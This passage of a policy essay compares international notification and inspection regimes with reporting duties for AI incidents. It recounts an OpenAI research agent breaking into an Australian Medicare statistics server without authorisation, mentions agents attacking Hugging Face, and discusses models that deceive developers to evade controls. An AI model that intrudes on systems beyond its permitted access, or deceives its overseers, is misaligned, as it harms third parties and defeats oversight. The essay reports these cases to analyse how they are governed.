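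Uruguay issued environmental permits for two pulp mills, in October 2003 and February 2005, without first informing the commission. Argentina sued in 2006 and asked the Court to halt construction until it ruled. The Court refused but warned that Uruguay was building at its own risk. The larger mill, owned by the Finnish company Botnia, began operating in November 2007.

In its *Pulp Mills* judgment of April 2010, the Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform the commission and to notify Argentina. Uruguay had argued that the companies gave the commission information themselves, but the Court held that this could not replace notice from the state. The Court also found that Uruguay had breached its duty to negotiate by authorising construction before talks ended. But it ruled for Uruguay on pollution, because Argentina had not proved that the mill was harming the river in breach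 of the treaty.

Argentina wanted the Court to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill and pay compensation, including for losses to tourism and farming. The Court ordered neither and declared only that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules. Uruguay would have been free to build once the negotiating period had ended, so the judges thought that dismantling the mill would be an inappropriate remedy for that breach. They rejected the claim for compensation because it depended on pollution that Argentina had failed to prove. The Court also issued only a declaration in a similar case in 2015, when it found that Costa Rica had built a road along the Nicaraguan border without assessing the environmental risk.

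Had Uruguay followed the procedure, Argentina would have gained some delay, some information and a chance to change Uruguay's mind. None of these can be restored once the mill is running, so a government that badly wants a project may reasonably conclude that it can skip the procedure and accept a reprimand years later. It may still face other consequences. Argentine protesters blocked a bridge between the two countries for more than three years, and the Spanish company behind the smaller mill dropped its plans for the site. But these setbacks came from the protests, which might have happened even if Uruguay had sent every notice on time.

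A court could strengthen the duty by halting work until the talks have taken place. Such an order would have been modest in 2006, but by 2010 it was too late to help.

### Warnings that came late

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities did not tell other countries about the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found fallout on their shoes and Swedish officials had asked Moscow where it came from. By then the radioactive cloud had crossed several countries, whose governments had lost more than two days in which they could have tested milk or kept children indoors.

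States adopted the Early Notification Convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and it entered into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. According to the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident*, the duty to notify covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, transport and radioactive power sources in spacecraft. Notifying other states of accidents with nuclear weapons remains voluntary. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify, which probably helped states agree on it so quickly.

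The dispute over China's reporting of COVID-19 is partly about when the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO began. On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan circulated internal notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak the next day from a statement on the city health commission's website. WHO asked the government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. China says it reported promptly. Its critics reply that Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January but no one published the sequence until 11 January, and that officials did not publicly confirm spread between people until 20 January. Because the deadline runs from the government's own assessment, outsiders cannot easily show that China missed it.

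Other governments were also slow to act on the warning they did get. WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many countries waited to see what would happen. The independent panel that later reviewed the response called February a lost month for this reason.

Honest reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told WHO about the omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for good science. The health regulations require governments to justify restrictions that go well beyond WHO's advice, but WHO cannot make them lift the restrictions. Health ministers will weigh this risk when deciding whether to report the next variant.

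### Do notices prevent misreading?

The best-known evidence comes from a rocket launch in 1995. On 25 January, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. Alberque and colleagues write that Russian officers mistook the rocket for an attack with American submarine-launched missiles. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. He did not use it, and the rocket came down in the sea.

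The incident shows that an unexpected launch can set off a real alarm, and that a notice is useless if it gets lost in the recipient's bureaucracy. It is weaker evidence that a notice would have prevented a war, because Russia did not fire even without one. Analysts disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision.

A notice that does arrive should help. The Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko argued in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) that crews who expect a test can follow the missile as routine. An attacker could announce a false test as cover, and Alberque and colleagues worry about this in the agreement between India and Pakistan, which allows several launches in one five-day window. The recipient can guard against this by comparing the missile's path with the declared impact area. Under the 1988 agreement, though, the sender chooses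 the size of that area, and a very large one would make the comparison less useful.

In November 2024 Russia warned the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. By Moscow's account, it gave about 30 minutes' notice, and the 1988 agreement did not require any because the missile's range was too short. Because the missile could carry nuclear warheads, Russia evidently thought a warning worthwhile even while fighting a country the United States was arming. This is probably the best recent evidence that a nuclear power takes seriously the danger that a launch will be misread, though it doesn't show what Washington would have done without the warning.

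### Which launch agreements states still observe

The 1988 agreement seems to be the best kept. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since it took effect. One reason may be that it is separate from other treaties. Both governments had put similar language into their drafts of a larger treaty on nuclear arsenals, and the United States proposed separating the launch rule from those talks, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The rule therefore outlived that treaty and its successor, New START, which expired on 5 February 2026. China Daily reported that after Russia suspended New START in 2023, its deputy foreign minister said it would keep sending launch notices to avoid dangerous escalation. Since the expiry, the main evidence that both sides still comply is that neither has accused the other of stopping. This evidence is weak because both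 sides keep the notices confidential.

More ambitious plans have failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to run a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. The plan stalled over American missile defences, funding, liability and tax, and the centre never opened. Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements last and intrusive ones tend to fail. This seems right, though the narrow ones may last partly because they require so little.

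Russia and China have had an agreement to notify each other of missile launches since 2009 and have extended it to December 2030. It covers missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km that either country fires in the other's general direction, and it now lets each country leave two launches a year unannounced. The notices are confidential, so it is hard to judge how well the two countries have complied. India and Pakistan must give each other 72 hours' notice of missile launches under an agreement that renews automatically, but each complains that the other has failed to announce some launches.

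The roughly 145 members of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code from 2002, are expected to announce their missile and space launches. Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States began sending them in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume. Outsiders cannot tell how well either country has complied since. China, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Pakistan do not take part.

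On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. China had told Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea only several hours earlier, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026). In August, the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile and space launches, including the missile class, launch area and planned trajectory (Gokce, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*, 2026).

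China's ambassador replied that his country had never joined the code and that its notice was a gesture of goodwill, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026). The code does not bind China, so China can shorten or drop its voluntary notices without breaking a promise to the countries near the missile's path. China does regularly issue safety warnings to aircraft and ships, but these need not reveal that the hazard is a missile.

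## Reporting AI dangers from firms to governments and between governments

A warning about AI usually has to pass from a firm to its own government, and then from that government to any others that might be affected. A government knows when it is about to test a missile because its own forces fire it, but it may not know that an AI model has escaped from a test and broken into someone else's computers, because a private company runs the model and keeps the logs. The law covers some of the reporting from firms to governments and almost none of the reporting between governments.

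### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to notify the European Commission about a model before anything has gone wrong. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this criterion, or of learning that it will. Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over 100 days. The run would pass the threshold on day 20, but the company would know this once it settled the plan, so it should notify the Commission before training starts or soon after. The notification still depends on the company's own count of its compute, which outsiders cannot easily check.

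The Act also requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report can lack detail, because the company must follow it with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

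California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

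- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and people die or are injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and people die or are injured
- a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent broke into a foreign ministry and hurt nobody, the incident would probably fit none of the four categories, unless the agent had also deceived the company running it.

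New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but its definitions closely follow California's and it has not yet taken effect. Illinois also has a measure, SB 315, and each additional state adds another office for developers to report to.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model above 10^25 FLOP; a serious incident | A critical safety incident | Much the same as California's |
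| Deadline | Two weeks for the model; 2 to 15 days for an incident, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
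| Status in December 2026 | In force; the Commission has had power to fine since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Only the European penalty is large enough to worry a big developer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. California's maximum would be trivial for the same company, so the state relies more on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit and on employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report dangers themselves.

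### The gap in US federal law

No general federal law requires an American developer to tell the federal government about a dangerous model or an incident involving one. President Biden came closest in October 2023, when he issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which puts state reporting requirements at some risk.

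In June 2026 the US Commerce Department could cut off every foreign user's access to Anthropic's best models by sending a letter. Yet if one of those models had broken into a foreign government's servers the same week, Anthropic would have had no general duty to tell the department.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, did not close the gap. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An outside auditor might well discover an incident that a company wanted to keep quiet, but unless something obliges the auditor to tell the government,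 the news may go no further than the company's board. The government also cannot fine a company for staying silent, whatever the company has promised under the Accord.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the position on 2 December as "no new laws, no real enforcement". AI companies themselves have been asking for regulation. In July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by AI companies and backed by the government, modelled on the one that regulates Wall Street brokers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release, and the review could later become compulsory, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with power to block unsafe models. On 30 November he added that Congress should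 require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies, and should make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next.

Placing evaluators inside the companies would do the most for reporting, because the government would no longer depend entirely on companies to report on themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only giants can afford to follow. This objection is reasonable for audits and waiting periods but much weaker for a duty to report incidents, which costs little for a firm with no incidents to report. California's law also already limits its penalties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

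### Twelve weeks to reach Canberra

In November 2026, the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that trace one report nearly day by day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password and read files that were not public.

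The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that, according to OpenAI, the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and there was no evidence it had reached patient records. But nobody in Australia noticed the breach, and OpenAI found it only because it had started reviewing old activity after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August.

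OpenAI then waited four more weeks. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, it emailed Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily inbox check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reported.

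None of the American or European deadlines clearly applied. The table shows what each would have required if it had, counting from 12 August.

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Days sooner than OpenAI's email | Why it probably did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | Not yet in force; nobody was hurt |
| EU Code, five days for a cyber breach | 17 August | 24 | Little harm, and none of it in the EU |
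| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | Nobody was hurt |

Even the strictest rule would have removed only 26 of the 83 days between the breach and the email. 54 of those days passed before OpenAI's team recorded the incident, and no deadline starts until the company knows about it. Such a rule may even give a company a reason not to look hard for incidents. OpenAI says it is now spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents, so two days of searching cost more than California's maximum penalty for failing to report one. A duty to report does little good without a duty to monitor. The EU's Code is better on this point because its signatories also promise to have ways of identifying serious incidents.

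The reports would also have gone to the wrong places. Authorities in New York, Brussels and California would each have learned that an American company's agent had entered an Australian government server, but none of them would have had to tell Australia. OpenAI in fact bypassed the US government and wrote directly to the victim. This was probably quicker than going through Washington, but OpenAI, as a foreign company, had to guess whom to contact and guessed badly.

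OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, but that he now thought it better to give early notice with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had kept quiet, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Checking the facts first is a respectable reason for delay, since companies that disclose too early sometimes have to correct themselves, but Services Australia needed only a sentence or two of information to fix the faulty server it left online for those four weeks.

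Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that Australia would create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). This duty does not exist yet. The government has accepted a recommendation to consider time-bound reporting, but the published review sets no rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

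Australia is also considering a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which could delay reporting. A company that might be prosecuted over an incident will consult its lawyers before reporting it, and they will probably advise it to wait. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties. The extent of that protection may matter more than whether the deadline is three days or five, especially for incidents that only the company can see.

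### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Very little law obliges a government that has received a report to warn anyone abroad. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under an arrangement that protects it, and California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but neither has to. The most important attempt at a regular channel between governments is between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the frontier models.

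In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and required little of either government, since neither had any obvious wish to hand that decision to a machine. It included no way to verify compliance and no duty to report anything.

When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,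 2026).

If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and got into the network of a Chinese power utility, Chinese defenders would see a skilled intrusion from the United States into a system that an enemy would want to disable in a war. They would suspect American intelligence. A quick message from Washington saying that a company's test had gone wrong, with enough technical detail for China to check, might stop Beijing from retaliating.

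But Washington can send that message only if the company has told it what happened, and no general federal law requires the company to do so. In the Medicare case, the first notice came twelve weeks after the intrusion, which would have given China that long to reach its own conclusion about who was responsible. A better hotline would not shorten this delay, because it occurs before the American company reports to the government. Beijing may hear sooner from its own firms, since rules in force since November 2025 require network operators in China to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Those rules, however, mainly cover incidents on the operators' own networks.

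Beijing might also doubt the message. An intelligence agency whose operation has failed could blame a runaway AI agent, much as an attacker could announce a missile test to disguise a strike. Beijing would want the agent's logs to rule this out, but the sender would be reluctant to share them because they would show how its best models find and exploit weaknesses.

The governments have settled few of the details that would make the channel work. A "serious" incident would trigger a warning, but the term still has no shared definition, and it is unclear whether a near miss counts. The warning would go to the other government, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly,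 according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but he did not give a deadline in hours or say when it would start to run. The governments have not said publicly what a warning must contain, such as the name of the company or a description of the flaw. By comparison, the 1988 agreement on missile launches specified the trigger, recipient, deadline and content of a warning in a very short text.

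Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that they pledged closer cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether specialists from the two sides also held a separate round of talks. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese version was vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it did not mention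 major military actions.

The November meeting produced a statement of principle about weapons, and two somewhat different accounts of it, but no public rules for the channel. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They seem to get on well, which helps to start a channel. To keep one going after they leave office, or when relations worsen, the two governments would need named officials who are on duty and know what to send.

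### A call from everybody else

Countries that host few frontier developers have the least power to demand warnings about AI dangers, though they would gain the most from them. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders published a joint statement on the subject, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it, and the signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya and the president of the European Commission. Australia's Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also signed, about two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach and three days before he told the public about it.

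They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

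A duty to meet when a model crosses a threshold would fill a gap, because the US-China channel and most incident laws apply only after something has gone wrong. It resembles the EU's notification requirement at 10^25 FLOP, but it would inform many governments and would depend on a model's capabilities, which are harder to measure than its training compute. However, the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at its launch.

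Without the United States and China, a reporting system would mostly collect reports from victims, but it would still be useful. If twenty governments had shared information last summer, some might have noticed that the same company's agents were probing their websites, since OpenAI has by now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents. They would have had to detect the intrusions first, however, which Australia did not do.

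### Pledges to pause and threats to leave

While governments work out what to require, companies make their own conditional promises. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported.

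The reasoning is the same as in an arms race between states, where stopping alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But if two companies each promise to pause only when they are clearly ahead, they will never both be bound to pause at the same time, because they can't both be ahead. In a close race, when people most fear that companies will cut corners, neither has to stop. A company with a lead can pause only until the others catch up, and it judges for itself how large the lead is.

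OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has contained a similar condition since April 2025. The company may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it says it would first check that the danger had really changed and would announce the decision. A promise to hold back for as long as others do could help where companies face an assurance problem, but each company needs to know what the others are doing and usually has to rely on what they choose to publish. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei revealed in his essay of 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The delay showed that a company will sometimes slow down without a law or a treaty, but rivals that learn of a pause from an essay cannot plan their own pauses around it.

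Companies can also refuse a procedure openly. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to companies that refuse the Code, and the Commission has said that it may ask them for more information. But the deadlines of two to 15 days are in the Code, so the only deadline for a company that stays out is to report "without undue delay", and the Commission would have to argue afterwards about what that means.

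A company can go further and threaten to leave a market. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. A few days later he said it had no plans to leave. Few developers would want to give up a market of some 450 million mostly well-off people, so European officials had good reason to doubt his threat. A threat to withhold one product is more credible because carrying it out costs less. In 2024, Meta kept its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

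Governments of smaller markets are more vulnerable to firms withdrawing their services. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news on its service in Australia for about a week, in protest at a law that would have made it pay publishers. The government amended the law, and Facebook restored the news. AI firms may use the same tactic against Australia's planned AI regulator if its penalties are heavy, although OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

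Leaving Australia would protect OpenAI from the regulator more than it would protect the country from OpenAI's models. The agent that opened the Medicare files was running inside OpenAI and was not a product on sale in Australia. It could have reached the same server even if OpenAI had never had an Australian customer.

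## Declarations and inspections in arms control

A government that receives an incident report from an AI company usually has to trust that it is accurate. Arms control negotiators have long had the same problem with states, and they address it through verification, which means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping its commitments. Verification normally begins with a declaration, a party's formal account of its materials, sites or activities. Inspectors then check this account against what they find.

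### Counting plutonium

The IAEA runs the largest system of this kind. It calls its checks safeguards, and in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities, according to a statement by the IAEA (2025). Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the agency. The operator of each plant keeps accounts of its material and takes stock at intervals. Inspectors verify both, and work out the "material unaccounted for":

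MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

Suppose a store of sealed containers starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should then hold 550 kg. If a stocktake finds only 547 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Inspectors would want an explanation, because the MUF for sealed containers should be zero. A plant that handles plutonium as a powder or liquid nearly always has some MUF, because no measurement is exact.

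The IAEA judges how much a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency defines this as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is a planning figure rather than a safe limit, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency's advisers offered their numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. A state could also remove material a little at a time, so inspectors add up the gaps over successive periods.

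This accounting works worst at the biggest plants. If a factory separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 0.5%, the uncertainty is 40 kg, or five significant quantities. A theft of 8 kg could easily go undetected within that margin, which is one reason the agency also relies on cameras and seals.

Inspectors also have to visit often enough to detect missing material before a state can make it into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days to make bomb components from plutonium metal, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Stocks of separated plutonium therefore need the most frequent visits.

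### How many containers to check

Measuring every container would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. Suppose the operator has falsified a share f of the items, for example by emptying containers and refilling them with something else. By the same algebra as for the unilateralist's curse, where one mistaken actor out of n was enough to cause harm, n checks catch at least one false item with a probability of about

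P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the declared items are false and inspectors check 100 at random, the chance that they find at least one false item is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. They would need 299 checks to reach 95% and 459 to reach 99%.

The formula slightly understates the odds of detection, because inspectors do not check the same item twice. If 10 of 1,000 containers are false, 100 checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr tested the agency's own planning formula, which is also an approximation, and found that an exact calculation would save at most three samples per inspection plan.

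Inspectors do not know f, but they can work out how large it must be for the cheating to matter. If a store holds 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, an operator who wants 8 kg can empty eight of them, and inspectors must check 250 to have a 90% chance of finding one. The operator could instead take 5% from each of 160 containers. A random sample of 14 would probably include one of these, but the inspectors would have to notice that 50 grams were missing from it. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when containers hold differing amounts, which makes the number of emptied containers uncertain.

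Inspectors count or identify items to find out whether any are missing. According to Nuclear Engineering International, radiation instruments can measure the material in a container with an uncertainty of 1 to 10%, and laboratory analysis of a sample reduces this to between 0.1 and 1%. Laboratory analysis is slow and expensive, so inspectors use it on fewer items.

Sampling declared items does not help inspectors find a site that the state has left off its declaration. They draw their sample from the state's own list, so even checking every declared container would bring them no closer to finding a secret plant.

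### What changed after Iraq

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency began developing ways to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol has to report on many other things, including uranium mines, some research, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces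 with a cloth and have a laboratory test it for the tiny particles that enrichment scatters, which are very hard to clean away.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 182 states with comprehensive agreements, and 137 of them had the protocol in force. For 75 of these, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Even the stronger conclusion means only that inspectors looked at the country as a whole and saw no sign of hidden activity, which does not prove that there is none.

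### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, can request one anywhere on another member's territory under the convention's article on consultations, cooperation and fact-finding.

If one state suspects another of making nerve agent in a warehouse, it can request a challenge inspection, naming the site and setting out its evidence. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets the timetable, with the hours counted from when the inspectors land.

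| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 or more hours before | The head of the convention's inspecting body tells the suspected state which site the team will visit |
| 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| 12 | The state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | The state must accept the boundary in the request or propose a wider one |
| 36 | The state must have brought the team to the boundary, where the team starts watching the exits |
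| 108 | After up to 72 hours of argument over the boundary, the state must let the team inside |
| 192 | The team has had its maximum of 84 hours on the site and leaves, unless the state agrees to an extension |

The suspected state can have five days between learning which site is under suspicion and giving inspectors access. If it has already declared the site, it must bring the inspectors to the boundary within 24 hours, and access follows much sooner.

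Five days is long enough to move a good deal of equipment. While they wait, inspectors can take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the site and inspect departing trucks, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. This gap matters less for chemical weapons than it would for something small, because a production line does not fit in a car and its residues may remain in the drains.

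Once inside, the team negotiates with the host over what it may see, an arrangement called "managed access". The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It can also restrict sample analysis to testing for the chemicals listed in the convention or their breakdown products. If it keeps a room closed, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is happening there. The team reports on how well the host cooperated, so the other members will at least learn about any obstruction.

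### Who can stop an inspection

The convention's Executive Council has 41 members and can cancel a challenge inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request. It may do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention, and three-quarters of all its members, or 31, must vote to cancel. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite default, under which an inspection would begin only if 30 of the 51 members of its council voted for it. Nobody has used this rule yet because the treaty has not entered into force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

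Abstentions have opposite effects under the two rules. Suppose 20 council members want an inspection, ten oppose it, and the rest abstain to avoid offending anyone. A chemical inspection would go ahead because its opponents are 21 votes short of cancelling it, while a nuclear inspection would not because its supporters are ten votes short of starting it.

The chemical rule guards against a suspect whose allies would protect it, while the test-ban rule guards against governments that would use inspections to harass or spy on a rival. The difference is partly justified, because a test-ban inspection could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and last up to 130 days, and a worldwide network of sensors would often give the council some evidence before it voted. But a powerful state could block an inspection if only 22 council members abstained, and many governments would find abstaining more comfortable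 than taking a side.

### Why nobody has asked for one

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, although governments have suspected violations. The United States, for example, has formally accused Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar of breaking the convention.

A state that suspects another of a violation has several reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. It must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or an intercepted phone line. If the suspect removes the evidence before inspectors arrive, the accuser will have helped it obtain a favourable report. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council must then consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may ask it to pay some of the cost. The suspect may also respond by requesting an inspection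 of one of the accuser's military laboratories.

Governments have found less confrontational ways to use inspectors. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors to analyse samples taken on British soil, which did not require Russia's permission. This approach works when a weapon has been used and left traces in a cooperative country, but it does not help inspectors investigate a stockpile that is still in storage.

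The possibility of a challenge inspection might deter some cheating. The absence of requests doesn't show whether it does, because governments would also make no requests if they thought the procedure useless. Each year without a request probably makes the first one harder to send, because it will look more hostile and less routine.

### Eighteen visits a year

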